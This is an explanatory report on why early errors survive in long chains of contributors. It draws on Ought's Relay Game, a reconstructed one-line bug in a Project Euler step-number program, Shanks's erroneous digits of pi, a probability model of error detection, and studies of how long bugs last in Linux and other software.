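# How early errors survive in long chains of contributors, and what checking does about it

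## The relay experiment and its 41-person chain

Many kinds of work pass from one person to the next. A programmer takes over a colleague's code and later hands it to somebody else, and doctors and nurses add to the same patient record shift after shift. Each newcomer inherits both the useful work and the mistakes of the people before. Mistakes made near the start deserve separate attention because later work comes to depend on them, and because every later contributor has a chance to notice them but may still pass them on. Such a mistake is an *early error*, and it *survives* if it is still in the work when the last person has finished.

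Between September and November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran a small programming experiment called the Relay Game, with input from Owain Evans and the research group Ought. Volunteers worked in relay to solve mathematical puzzles. Each person worked for ten minutes, then passed code and notes to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. In the longest run, 41 people worked on one puzzle, and a one-line bug in the code persisted through to the last person.

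This report also takes its terms from the game. A *chain* is a sequence of contributors who work on the same artefact one after another, as the 41 people did. The *artefact* is what they build or edit, which was a program in the game but could be a document or a patient record elsewhere. A *turn* is one person's time working on the artefact. Turns lasted ten minutes in the game but can last a shift or several months in other settings. A *handoff* is the moment when the artefact and any notes pass from one contributor to the next.

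### The hypothesis behind the game

Each person had only ten minutes on a hard puzzle because the group was studying *factored cognition*, the hypothesis that hard thinking tasks can be split into small, self-contained pieces that different people solve in minutes. LessWrong's wiki entry *Ought* describes the group as a non-profit in AI alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

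Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains the idea with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question from an unfamiliar branch of physics. They will probably fail, because learning the physics takes longer than that. In the next version, they can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that the answers come back at once. Every copy then gets 100 helpers of its own, which puts 10,000 on the second level, and so on down. Ought wanted to know which tasks, if any, would stay out of reach however many levels were added.

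"Self-contained" is a demanding condition. Under the strict version of factored cognition, someone who solves one piece of a physics problem need not have seen the problem, or even know that it concerns physics, whereas an engineer who designs a car battery normally knows that it is going into a car. Ought cared about pieces this small because it wanted to train machine-learning systems on human deliberation, and the only concrete way it knew to get such data was to record people taking explicit steps in narrow contexts. Those records would feed iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for building a strong AI system out of many calls to a weaker one.

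In this scheme, as in any chain, one wrong step can invalidate the final answer. *Factored Cognition*, from the open research collective EleutherAI, describes tests of nested arithmetic on a language model of the GPT-3 generation. Every step had to be right for the answer to be valid, and the model made more mistakes as the nesting got deeper.

The Relay Game was a loose test of the hypothesis. Its players worked in a line, and each could read the whole puzzle and build on everything earlier players had left. Factored cognition usually takes the form of a tree, in which a task branches into sub-tasks and each person sees one branch. Ought built separate software for that, called Mosaic, and ran experiments with it in 2019. Goldhaber and Evans concede that if the tree turns out to matter, the relay becomes less relevant to factored cognition. The line is more useful for studying early errors,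 since it resembles what happens when one person quits a project and another takes over.

### How a relay worked

Buck Shlegeris came up with the original idea for the game after reading Christiano. In his version, the players would use email. The first would receive a puzzle and have ten minutes to write a message to the second. He imagined a running list of tasks at the top of the message, such as "investigate approach A and summarise how promising it is", so that a newcomer could take the top item without understanding the rest. He didn't know how much efficiency would be lost by dividing work this way, but thought it would depend on the length of each turn. Ten-second turns seemed impossible to him, while two-week turns seemed much easier. For some programming where the next step is usually obvious, such as building the user interface of a web application, he guessed that he would lose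 less than a factor of two.

Goldhaber wrote the software for the actual experiment and replaced the email with a shared Google document for notes and a code editor. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of problems that require both a mathematical insight and a working program. One of the simpler ones asks in how many ways one hundred can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. For the number five, a person can list all six ways by hand (4+1, 3+2, 3+1+1, 2+2+1, 2+1+1+1 and 1+1+1+1+1). For one hundred there are more than 190 million, so the solver needs a method and code that carries it out correctly. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one person working alone would take 20 to 90 minutes on each of their chosen problems, and they expected the relay to take substantially longer.

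The first player received only the problem. Ten minutes later the second player took over the document and the editor, and so on until somebody computed the correct answer, which Project Euler can verify automatically. That verification was the only *check* built into the design, a check being any act meant to find errors rather than extend the work. It was perfectly reliable, but players learned only whether their number was right, not which line to look at or how far off the number was.

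### What the players achieved

In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, put in 48 hours of work, and solved four of the problems. Only 25 problems had chains of more than five people.

The relay solved only four of its 40 problems, but many of the failures are better described as abandoned attempts. Forty-eight hours is about 288 ten-minute turns, or about seven per problem. Most volunteers worked on only a few problems, while a smaller group did much of the work and spread its time thinly. The 15 problems with chains of five people or fewer got at most 50 minutes each, less than a single competent programmer would have needed for the harder ones. Excluding these short chains would not leave four successes out of 25, because one of the successes, Prize Strings, took only three turns.

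Goldhaber and Evans set the relay time for a number of problems beside an estimated time for one person. Three of them give an idea of the range:

| Problem | Relay time | Estimated solo time |
|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 30 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Palindromic Sums | 100 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 410 minutes, unsolved | 80 minutes |

On Prize Strings, the three players built quickly on one another's work, and the handoffs added almost no time. On Pandigital Step Numbers, players had already spent five times the solo estimate when the relay stopped. Nobody knows how much longer they would have needed, so that figure doesn't measure the slowdown. The same is true of most of the problems, which is why Goldhaber and Evans warn against comparing the two columns directly.

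Participants came close to solving some of the unsolved problems. Seven people made significant progress on one called Empty Chairs, improving a heavily mathematical solution step by step. The best of 13 attempts at another, A Scoop of Blancmange, was off by only 0.00000001. The problem still counts as unsolved because the website marks all wrong answers the same way, however close they are.

There is some doubt in the other direction, about how far the solved problems were solved by relay. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher and critic of factored cognition, later passed on a participant's account in which people kept repeating each other's work until one person ignored the notes and solved the entire problem in one turn. The account is second-hand, and Wentworth was unsure of details such as the length of a turn. It does not fit Prize Strings, where successive versions show players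 building on what they received, but a count of solved problems does not show which were solved by relay and which by one person working alone.

### The chain of 41

The problem Pandigital Step Numbers concerns numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighbouring digits always differ by one. Its chain of 41 turns was the longest in the experiment and took up about a seventh of all the volunteers' work. The players made substantial progress but did not get the answer. Goldhaber and Evans trace this to a single line of code, which incorrectly set a number's first digit to "False" in the program's record of digits.

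They claim only that this line persisted to the last player in the chain and "probably contributed" to the failure. They add that the problem was large and complex enough that the bug was hard to find in only ten minutes.

There is no record of the turn at which the line entered the code. It was there before the last turn, but either 40 people or only a handful could have had it in front of them. Calling it an early error is therefore an interpretation, although a natural one, and no one has shown that 41 programmers missed the bug, as is commonly said. It is also unclear how many of them were looking for faults. A player might have spent ten minutes looking for a fault without finding it, or spent that time extending the program on the assumption that the existing code worked. The bug would survive either way, but the two cases call for different remedies.

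"Probably contributed" allows for other faults. Goldhaber and Evans do not report running the program with the line corrected, so the repair might have produced the right answer or exposed a second mistake. They plausibly explain the bug's survival by the ten-minute limit, but they did not test this by giving other players half an hour with the same code.

The case is still useful because it shows that a one-line defect can survive a handoff between willing programmers, even when a correct answer exists and a free website can confirm it. It doesn't show how often this happens, and the longest chain is a poor basis for a guess because a relay ended as soon as somebody got the right answer. Chains that caught their errors therefore tended to stop early, and only a chain in which something stayed wrong or unfinished could run to 41 turns.

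### How much weight the experiment bears

Goldhaber and Evans published their account on July 17, 2020, some twenty months after the last relay. They describe the work as exploratory, which is why writing it up had not been a priority. No control group solved the same problems alone under the same conditions, and the solo times are estimates. The players were new to this way of working and might have improved with practice as they developed strategies for dividing problems and coordinating. Goldhaber and Evans therefore conclude only that, with inexperienced players, relay is "probably" less efficient on Project Euler problems than the usual way of working.

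Wentworth wrote in 2022 that anyone with a few years in an ordinary company would have predicted the outcome, because he thought people are bad at dividing cognitive work and businesses show it daily. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had predicted something similar before the first relay. He expected a slowdown of more than fiftyfold, to over 250 hours of work or 1,500 turns, on a harder puzzle that Shlegeris had used as an illustration. He was more hopeful about a 45-minute problem, though he thought it plausible that the fifth person would ignore the first four and work out the answer.

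Shah nevertheless rejected Wentworth's inference. The schemes that interest alignment researchers would use many copies of one AI system, and all of them could use the same careful protocol for working together without extra effort, whereas human organisations have to teach such a protocol to each new member. The disagreement is about whether the relay failed because dividing the work is inherently inefficient or because strangers were dividing it without a practised method. The 2018 experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because none of its groups had such a method.

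When a reader asked what larger question the experiment had been meant to inform, Goldhaber answered that it had not turned out to be particularly informative, and he did not think there was much to conclude about that question. The groups had found the problems hard, and he could not say whether the cause was the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software. He did gain some practical intuitions about how to design software and notes for people who arrive in the middle of a problem.

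Ought did not continue the relay. In its next published experiment with human participants, people judged the separate steps of an argument (Evans, 2020, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*). The method could expose some invalid arguments by picking out an implausible step, but participants disagreed so much about which steps were valid that it was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. The alignment researcher Wei Dai commented under Evans's post that these results did not seem very conclusive either, and asked what had happened to the further experiments. By August 2022 Ought had become an applied AI lab of ten people, working on a research assistant called Elicit.

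## How one wrong line gives a plausible wrong answer

The 41 players were writing a program to solve *Step Numbers*, problem 178 on Project Euler, which is to count the pandigital step numbers less than 10⁴⁰, meaning those with at most forty digits. In a step number, neighbouring digits differ by one, and a pandigital number contains all ten digits at least once. The problem's example, 45656, is a step number but is not pandigital because it contains only the digits 4, 5 and 6.

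*All Euler problems*, an archive of worked solutions, gives 126,461,847,755 as the right answer. Writing these numbers down at one per second would take about 4,000 years, so a program has to count them without listing them.

### Counting with a row of marks

The usual method builds numbers from left to right. After a 6, the next digit can only be 5 or 7. After a 0 it can only be 1, and after a 9 only 8. The program tracks which digits a number contains with a *bitmask*, a row of ten on/off marks, one for each digit from 0 to 9, which all start off. When a digit appears, the program turns its mark on, and the mark stays on if the digit appears again. The program counts a full-length number only if all ten marks are on.

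The method is fast because the program tracks only an unfinished number's last digit, its marks and how many digits are still to come. Two unfinished numbers that match on all three have the same possible endings, so the program can count those endings once and reuse the result. Brumme's *Problem 178* gives working code. Ten marks allow 1,024 combinations, and with ten possible last digits and forty possible lengths that makes 409,600 situations. The code processes them in less than a hundredth of a second. It prints only a total, so there is no list in which a person might notice a missing number.

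### What the faulty line probably did

Goldhaber and Evans do not describe the effects of setting the first digit to "False", so the rest of this explanation is reconstructed from their one sentence about the bug.

On the most natural reading, the program picked a first digit, say 9, and left the mark for 9 at "False" when it should have been "True". It marked all later digits correctly. A number could then pass the final test only if its first digit appeared again later, because the repeat would set the mark to "True". The program would leave out every pandigital step number whose first digit never recurs.

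The sentence could also refer to the first mark in the row, the one for 0, but that seems less likely. No number begins with 0, so that mark should be off at the start anyway. A program that kept switching it off would never find all ten marks on and would return a total of zero, which somebody would probably have questioned.

A line like this can look normal, and a player could not tell from that line alone whether it was wrong. Brumme's program also begins with all ten marks off. This is correct because its next instruction marks the current digit before doing anything else. If a program instead marked a digit only when adding it to an existing number, the first digit would need a separate instruction, and the same blank row would be a mistake.

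### The bug in miniature

The fault is easier to follow with fewer digits. Step numbers also make sense in base 3, which writes numbers with only 0, 1 and 2. *A033075*, an entry in the online encyclopedia of number sequences OEIS, defines them for any base under the alternative name "esthetic numbers". The base 3 digits don't need to be converted into ordinary numbers here.

There are four step numbers with three digits in base 3, namely 101, 121, 210 and 212. Only 210 contains all three digits, so the right count is 1. The faulty program handles 210 as follows:

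| Digit added | Correct marks for 0, 1, 2 | Faulty marks for 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | no, no, yes | no, no, no |
| 1 | no, yes, yes | no, yes, no |
| 0 | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, no |

At the end, the mark for 2 is still off, although 210 begins with a 2. The program rejects 210 and returns a count of 0.

With four digits the right count is 3, for 1012, 1210 and 2101. The faulty program accepts 1012 and 1210 because the opening 1 appears again in both, which corrects its mark. It rejects 2101 because the 2 does not appear again, so it gives a count of 2. With five digits it finds four of the five numbers, and with six digits eight of the nine. In base 3 the program misses exactly one number at each length, so the relative error shrinks as the numbers get longer.

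### The same fault with ten digits

In base 10, the shortest pandigital step number has ten digits. It must use each digit once, and adjacent digits must differ by one, so the digits can only run straight up or straight down. The upward run, 0123456789, begins with 0 and so isn't a ten-digit number, which leaves only 9876543210. A correct program set to ten digits returns 1, and the faulty one returns 0 because the 9 never appears again.

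The damage at greater lengths is surprisingly narrow. A step number moves through the digits the way a person moves on a ladder without skipping rungs. If it starts at 5 and has to reach both 0 and 9, it must pass 5 again on the way from one end to the other. The same holds for every first digit from 1 to 8, so the faulty program counts all of those numbers correctly. Only 9 is at the end of the ladder, and the program misses only the numbers that start with 9 and never return to it. Working out the counts gives these figures:

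| Length of the numbers | Right count | Faulty count |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 1 | 0 |
| 11 digits | 3 | 2 |
| 12 digits | 14 | 5 |
| All lengths up to 40 digits | 126,461,847,755 | 116,427,609,947 |

The final answer is about 8 percent too low, but it has the right number of digits, and hardly anybody has an intuition about whether there should be 116 or 126 billion of these numbers.

Some sensible checks would not have caught the error either. A player might have compared the program's count of all step numbers, pandigital or not, with the OEIS figures, which are 9 with one digit, 17 with two and 32 with three. The faulty program could reproduce those exactly, since the marks don't affect these counts. Another check uses a symmetry that Brumme points out. Replacing every digit with nine minus itself turns 10123456789 into 89876543210, and each solution that starts with 1, 2, 3 or 4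 has a mirror image that starts with 8, 7, 6 or 5. The faulty program passes this check too. The numbers it misses start with 9, and their mirror images would start with 0, so the check does not cover them.

The ten-digit case exposes the fault at once. A player would only have to change the limit from 40 to 10, run the program and compare the result with a number anyone can find by hand. The player could then narrow the search by following 9876543210 through the code to see which mark was still off at the end. Goldhaber and Evans do not report whether anyone tried this.

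A small test case can expose the error only if it includes numbers with at least ten digits. No shorter number can contain all ten digits, so the correct program and the faulty one both return 0. The problem statement gives no count for a smaller limit that players could have used as a test.

### Visible and silent errors

A *visible* error produces a result that a person can recognise as wrong without knowing the right answer, such as a crash, a negative count, or a patient's record showing an age of 300. A *silent* error produces the kind of result everyone expected. The computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie makes a related distinction between "signaled" and "unsignaled" failures.

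If the faulty line had contained a misspelt command, the program would probably have stopped with a message pointing to the line, and the player whose turn it was would have had to repair it before doing anything else. A silent error doesn't interrupt anyone, so the next player receives a program that runs and has apparently been running for some time.

Whether someone notices an error also depends on what they already know. A result of 0 for ten-digit numbers is obviously wrong to a player who has thought of 9876543210, but a player who hasn't may find it reasonable that such numbers only start to appear at greater lengths.

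A player who submitted 116,427,609,947 to the website would have learned that it was wrong, but not why. The player would have received the same verdict if the program had counted only numbers with exactly forty digits, if it had let numbers begin with 0, or if the player had mistyped the answer.

### A dropped zero in π

Silent errors are much older than computers. William Shanks calculated π by hand and published 607 decimal places in 1853 and 707 in 1873, but only the first 527 were right.

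Shanks's method reduced π to two long sums of ever smaller fractions. For the larger sum he worked out 506 terms, and in the final version he carried each to 709 decimal places. D. F. Ferguson eventually found the mistake and described it in *A New Approximation to π* (1947). In one term, Shanks had 008482897 where the correct digits are 0080482897. Leaving out the zero moved all the later digits of that term one place to the left.

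Brian Hayes retraced the calculation in *Pencil, Paper, and Pi* (American Scientist, 2014) and thinks Shanks made the slip while copying. Shanks had already published 530 places and was extending them. The digits of this term repeat every 210 places, so he could continue it by copying digits he already had. Hayes calls this a plausible hypothesis that nobody can prove without further documents.

A wrong digit of π looks just like a right one, and Shanks missed an error although he checked his work regularly. According to MacTutor's *William Shanks*, a biography from the University of St Andrews, he calculated new digits all morning and checked them all afternoon. When he returned to π twenty years later, he corrected some errors in his earlier figures but not this one, and he extended the wrong result by another hundred decimal places.

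Others came close to catching the error. An independent calculation published in 1854 confirmed the first 500 places, stopping 27 places before the correct digits ended. Augustus De Morgan, a leading mathematician of the time, had doubts about Shanks's work. Yet nobody seems to have checked the later digits until Ferguson did in 1945 (1944 by MacTutor's account), using a different formula. His result disagreed with Shanks's from the 528th place.

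Even then, the exact errors were hard to identify. Ferguson found a further mistake in another term and concluded that Shanks had omitted all its digits from the 569th place on. Hayes tested that explanation, but it did not reproduce Shanks's published figures. Omitting just five digits and moving the later ones up to close the gap did reproduce them as far as the 601st place, where the figures differ again. Even with the correct value of π and a computer to test possible slips, Hayes could not find a simple error that accounts for the rest.

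## The probability that an early error survives

A silent error can easily get past one person, but it survives only if everybody who works on the artefact afterwards misses it too. A simple model gives a rough idea of the odds. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from the Relay Game, where nobody measured how often players made or caught mistakes.

### A simple model of a chain

Suppose that n people work in turn and that each adds an error with probability p. If nobody removes errors, the result is clean only when all n people avoid making one, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2 percent, one turn is clean 98 percent of the time, but a chain of 41 turns is clean only 44 percent of the time.

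Now suppose that each later contributor also has a chance d, the *detection probability*, of finding and fixing a given error during their turn. An error made at turn k survives only if all n − k later contributors miss it. If they miss it independently, it survives with probability (1 − d)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Multiplying this by p for each turn and adding up all the turns gives the average number of errors left at the end:

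p × [1 − (1 − d)ⁿ] / d

As the chain gets longer, (1 − d)ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the average number of errors approaches p/d. With p at 2 percent and d at 10 percent, that limit is 0.2 errors, and the average is almost there after 41 people. Without repairs, the average would be 0.82 errors at that point and would keep rising with each person added. Repairs also raise the chance of an error-free result from 44 to 82 percent, even though each person misses nine errors in ten.

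This makes the relay's bug harder to explain. In the model, people are most likely to fix early errors, because more people see them. An error from turn 5 of 41 has 36 people after it and survives with probability 0.9³⁶, or about 2 percent. An error from turn 40 survives 90 percent of the time. More than half of the errors left at the end come from the last seven turns.

A lower d would remove the difficulty, but d would have to be below 2 percent for the error from turn 5 to have an even chance of surviving. Alternatively, the model may be too simple. It assumes that d is the same for every error at every turn, and that people miss errors independently of one another.

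### Three ways an early error can last

The artefact usually grows. If each person adds about the same amount but has time to examine only a fixed amount, the share that each new person can examine shrinks. If d at turn j is c/j, where c is a constant, survival is roughly (n/k)⁻ᶜ, which falls much more slowly than when d is constant. With c at 0.5, the sixth person has an 8 percent chance of fixing an error from turn 5, and the 41st has about a 1 percent chance. Multiplying all 36 chances of a miss gives a survival of about 36 percent. Another 41 people would remove only about 29 percent of the remaining errors, compared with nearly 99 percent if d stayed at 10 percent.

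Errors also differ in d. Suppose half have a d of 20 percent and the other half a d of zero, perhaps because nobody in the chain knows enough to recognise them. The average is still 10 percent, but an error from turn 5 now survives about 50 percent of the time. People fix the easy errors quickly, and after ten turns about nine in ten of the remaining errors are ones nobody in the chain can find. A less extreme spread has a weaker effect in the same direction.

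Contributors' misses can also be correlated. A player who assumes that the inherited code works will tend to miss whatever the previous player missed. If the first person after turn 5 has a 10 percent chance of fixing the error, but each of the 35 people after that has only a 1 percent chance, the error survives 63 percent of the time. In the extreme case, where everyone misses exactly what the first person missed, 36 readers are no more likely to fix the error than one, and it survives 90 percent of the time.

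One surviving bug is not enough evidence to choose among these explanations, because its survival would be unremarkable under any of them. Even the original model could still be right about the relay, because nobody knows when the faulty line entered the code. If it entered at turn 36, it would have a 59 percent chance of surviving under a constant d of 10 percent.

Separating the explanations would require many errors with known dates. If growth is the cause, even a new error should be hard to find once the artefact is large. If errors differ in how hard they are to find, new errors should on average be easier to find than old ones, whatever the artefact's size. If misses are linked, a person who arrives without the earlier contributors' assumptions should find old errors unusually often.

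### How long bugs last in real code

Software projects keep dated records of every change, so researchers can estimate when a bug entered the code and when somebody fixed it. If d were constant, the same fraction of the remaining bugs would disappear in each period, and bug lifetimes would follow an exponential distribution.

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, measured how long security flaws lasted in 11 large open-source projects, including Linux, Firefox and PHP. They collected 5,914 flaws that had a known repair and an entry in the public CVE catalogue, and could date most of them. The flaws lasted 1,501 days on average, with a median of 1,078. An exponential curve fitted the lifetimes very well up to about 4,200 days, a range that included 94 percent of the flaws. On that curve, developers fix about 22 percent of the remaining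 flaws each year.

Most of the dates behind these figures are estimates, which the researchers made from the age of the lines around each repair. When they tried the method on 1,171 flaws with known dates, the errors in individual estimates had a standard deviation of more than 900 days, so only averages over many flaws are reliable. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) cites a median lifetime of 438 days for security bugs, from a 2017 study by Li and Paxson that deliberately estimated a lower bound. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested this earlier method against the known dates and found that it did worse, with estimates 347 days too short on average.

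The good exponential fit favours a constant d, but other results from the same study point towards the growing artefact. The average lifetime of the flaws rose by about 43 days with each year of repair, and it was closely correlated with the age of the code as a whole. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought it unlikely that lifetimes rose because developers were introducing fewer flaws and working through a backlog of old ones. That should have changed the shape of the curve, which had only stretched. Age is not the same as size, but *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) cites work by Wedel and colleagues in which code size was the most important factor in how long defects lasted.

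A much larger count, of ordinary bugs as well as security flaws, fits a constant d badly. When Linux developers repair a bug, they often add a "Fixes:" tag that names the change which introduced it. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, collected 125,183 such pairs from the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. This is a post on a venture fund's blog and has not been through peer review, but the method is simple and uses public records. The bugs lasted 2.1 years on average, and the oldest lasted 20.7 years. The median was only 0.7 years, about half of what an exponential curve with that average would give. The rest of the distribution departs from the curve in the same way:

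| | Qu's count | Exponential curve with the same average |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed within one year | 57% | 38% |
| Lasted more than five years | 13.5% | 9% |
| Lasted more than ten years | 4.2% | 0.9% |

Developers fixed more bugs quickly than a constant d predicts, but also left more unfixed for a very long time. A mixture of easy and hard bugs produces this pattern. *Empirical Analysis of Temporal and Spatial Fault Characteristics in Multi-Fault Bug Repositories* (2025) reports that the fitted curve also underestimated the number of very old bugs in two collections from Java and Python programs.

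The two sets of results may be compatible. Developers often fix a bug before the next release, and a bug fixed that early usually gets no CVE entry. Many of the easy bugs would then be missing from the security data, and the remaining flaws would look more alike than bugs in general.

It is less clear what makes a bug hard to find. Location is part of it. Qu found that bugs lasted 4.2 years on average in the drivers for CAN bus, a network used in vehicles, and 1.1 years in BPF, a part of the kernel that gets much more automated testing. The type of bug also seems to matter. Race conditions, which appear only when two operations happen to overlap in time, lasted 5.1 years on average, against 2.2 years for attempts to use an empty memory address. But the differences between types that Alexopoulos and colleagues found in their combined data disappeared when they looked at Linux, Firefox and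 Chromium separately. Some projects had bugs that lasted longer and also had more bugs of certain types. The same could be true of different parts of the kernel.

Finding a bug and fixing it can also be difficult for different reasons. *SoK* (2026) covers 6,946 kernel bugs that an automated testing system reported and developers later fixed, and measures the time from the first crash to the repair. Races were among the bugs fixed more quickly. A race may go undetected for years, but the bug report seems to give developers a good idea of what to repair. The model's d combines finding and fixing, so we can't tell from a low value which step went wrong.

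The model also leaves out repairs that add errors. In 2006 a Linux developer removed an instruction to stop part of the networking code from locking up. The change created a memory leak that lasted 19 years. According to Qu, reproducing the leak required running one particular test in a loop for about 20 minutes, which apparently nobody had done. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) found that developers usually discovered incomplete security repairs in the kernel sooner, within 50 to 200 days, although a spelling error in one repair lasted 1,564 days.

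If 15 percent of repairs replace the old error with a new one, the effective d falls from 10 to 8.5 percent, and the average number of errors after 41 turns rises from 0.20 to 0.23. This change is small compared with the effects of growth or of differences between errors.

### The bugs missing from the data

All these lifetimes come from bugs that somebody eventually found, which distorts the averages, most of all for recent bugs. Suppose the true average lifetime is five years, with a constant d, and a researcher looks at bugs introduced four years ago. About 45 percent of them are still in the code and appear in no record of repairs. The other 55 percent lasted only 1.7 years on average, so the researcher would conclude that bugs disappear about three times as fast as they do. Statisticians call such data *right-censored*, because observation stops before some lifetimes have ended.

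In the Linux figures, for example, bugs introduced in 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average and those introduced in 2022 only 0.8 years, but a bug from 2022 could not have lasted ten years by the time of the count. Qu points this out and prefers to compare the share of bugs found within one year, which rose from 0 percent for 2010 to 69 percent for 2022.

That comparison is also unreliable, because the 69 percent is a share of only the 2022 bugs that developers had already found, which leaves out the slowest to be found. The 0 percent is hard to believe, since it would mean that nobody caught any of a whole year's new bugs within twelve months. The "Fixes:" tag became common only after 2013, so a bug introduced and repaired in 2010 would usually have left no tag to count. Detection may well have become faster, as Qu believes, but these figures exaggerate the change.

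Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, deals with part of the problem by counting an open case as having lasted "at least this long" instead of leaving it out. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* applies it to reported kernel flaws. The method can't account for flaws that nobody has reported, because they aren't in the data even as open cases.

This weakens the best evidence for a constant d. In the earlier example, half the errors each have a 20 percent chance of being found per turn, and people never find the rest. The errors they find will show exactly the pattern of a constant d, while the others will not appear in the data. A researcher could fit the curve perfectly and have no sign that half of the errors were still there. The good fit that Alexopoulos and colleagues found therefore cannot show how many flaws people never find.

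### Why bug-finding slows down

Testers of large programs had seen the effect of hard-to-find bugs long before these surveys. In 1984 Edward Adams published an analysis of the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. Testing had made the systems more reliable, but much more slowly than it would have if d were constant.

Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, offer an explanation. They give each bug a "virility" E, the proportion of tests that would trigger it. A bug survives t random tests with probability e⁻ᴱᵗ, which for small E is almost the same as (1 − E)ᵗ, the formula for a constant d with tests in place of people. But when they add up many bugs with different virilities, the chance that the next test fails falls only as k/t, for a constant k.

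For example, suppose that four bugs affect 10 percent, 1 percent, 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent of tests, respectively, and that testers remove each bug the first time it causes a failure.

| Tests already run | Chance that the next test fails |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 0.47% |
| 1,000 | 0.046% |

Each tenfold increase in testing makes the program about ten times more reliable. By 100 tests the most virile bug is almost certainly gone, and the second causes most failures. By 1,000 tests the second is almost certainly gone too, and the third causes most failures. If all four bugs instead had the average virility, about 2.8 percent, the chance of failure after 1,000 tests would be less than one in a trillion.

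A program that should run for 10,000 hours between failures needs at least 10,000 hours of testing, and Brady and colleagues argue that even this is a best case. In their model, each tenfold increase in testing removes roughly the same number of bugs, so the last few take far more testing to remove than the first.

The result applies to large systems with many bugs. A small program with only a few may follow the simple exponential curve, so the k/t rule may not describe the relay's code, which was small. Another of their observations is more relevant to a chain of people. A debugging team often improves a program quickly and then finds little more, but when it passes the program to another tester, important bugs soon turn up. Testers concentrate on the uses they know, so a bug that one team has almost no chance of triggering may be easy for the next to find.

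### Decades-old flaws found in 2026

In 2026, people using AI systems found flaws that had been in widely used software for ten or twenty years. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe several that a model from their company, Anthropic, found. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

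The OpenBSD flaw required two mistakes. A computer receiving data tells the sender which range has arrived, and OpenBSD checked the end of that range but not the start, which was normally harmless. The second mistake could crash the machine, but only if the start of the range was both below one limit and above another, which looks impossible. Because OpenBSD didn't check the start, an attacker could choose a value so far out of range that the computer's arithmetic overflowed and both comparisons came out true. A reader who examined either mistake alone would have had good reason to think it didn't matter.

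FFmpeg, a program that many online services use to process video, contained a flaw that ordinary use would never trigger. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into numbered slices, and it used the number 65,535 to mean "no slice here yet". Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, but an attacker could build a frame with 65,536, so that a real slice had the same number as the marker. FFmpeg would then write data in the wrong place. Testers had fed the program millions of randomly generated files, but presumably almost none had that many slices, so the flaw's virility was close to zero for those tests.

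It is hard to say at which turn this error entered the chain. The marker dates from 2003 but became dangerous only when somebody reorganised the code in 2010. Such histories may be typical. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* found that introducing a vulnerability took at least four changes on average. Assigning an error to a single turn k, as the model does, is therefore a simplification, because a later contributor can turn an old, harmless oddity into a serious error without touching the original line.

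Carlini and colleagues were describing their own company's product, and they chose three especially interesting cases. They could discuss fewer than 1 percent of the flaws, because the rest had not yet been fully repaired. Their examples show that very old flaws exist in carefully read code, but not how common such flaws are. Finding the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, along with several dozen other problems, took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000 in total.

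ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw* describes a Microsoft project in which one researcher and an intern used an AI tool to examine parts of the Linux kernel for three months. They reported 59 bugs with an average age of more than eight years, and three were over 20 years old. The average age is about four times the 2.1-year average in the Linux count, but the two figures measure different things. A search of today's code is much more likely to find a bug that stays for twenty years than one that stays for a month, because the short-lived bug has probably gone. Even so, with a constant d and a steady supply of new bugs, the bugs present today would have an average age equal to the average lifetime. We would expect the gap if some bugs are much harder to find than others, although the tool may also have been better at finding old ones.

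Some flaws survive for years after someone has noticed them. In October 2026, news reports such as *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) presented a flaw in PHP, the language behind a large share of websites, as an AI discovery. But Infobae's *Una inteligencia artificial encontró en dos días cómo explotar una falla* (2026) traces the first warning to the security researcher Stefan Esser in July 2004. PHP's developers partly repaired the flaw in 2020 and left a similar problem uncorrected in 2024. The hard part was turning the flaw into a working attack, which required making a server run out of memory at a precise moment and took a lot of repetitive trial and error. Researchers at the security firm Calif began using a language model on PHP on July 30, 2026, and had a method of attack two days later. PHP has since received a security update.

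## What is lost when work changes hands

A contributor's chance of finding an error depends partly on what they know when their turn begins, and much of what earlier contributors knew never reaches them. In the Relay Game, each newcomer received the code and a shared document of notes. Anything the previous player had not written down was lost, including why they had chosen a method, what they had tried and dropped, and which line they had meant to recheck.

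Losing a contributor's doubts is especially harmful when the error comes early. Someone who writes a line in a hurry and half suspects it is wrong is better placed than anyone else to find the fault. Ten minutes later, the next player doesn't know about that suspicion, and the line looks like all the others.

### The cost of getting oriented

One player described the experience in a comment under Goldhaber and Evans's account. Some problems were quick to understand, and the player could follow the work so far. Others came with a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took all ten minutes. The player compared the experience to returning to one's own project after a break without having noted what to do next.

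*Orientation time* is the time a newcomer needs before doing anything useful. If a turn lasts T minutes and orientation takes r of them, T − r minutes are left for work. Suppose a problem needs 45 minutes of useful work, and none of it is wasted or repeated. With ten-minute turns and two minutes of orientation, the chain needs six turns. If orientation takes eight minutes, it needs 23 turns, and if it takes ten, the chain never finishes. With one-hour turns, even eight minutes of orientation would hardly matter, because the first person could solve the problem alone.

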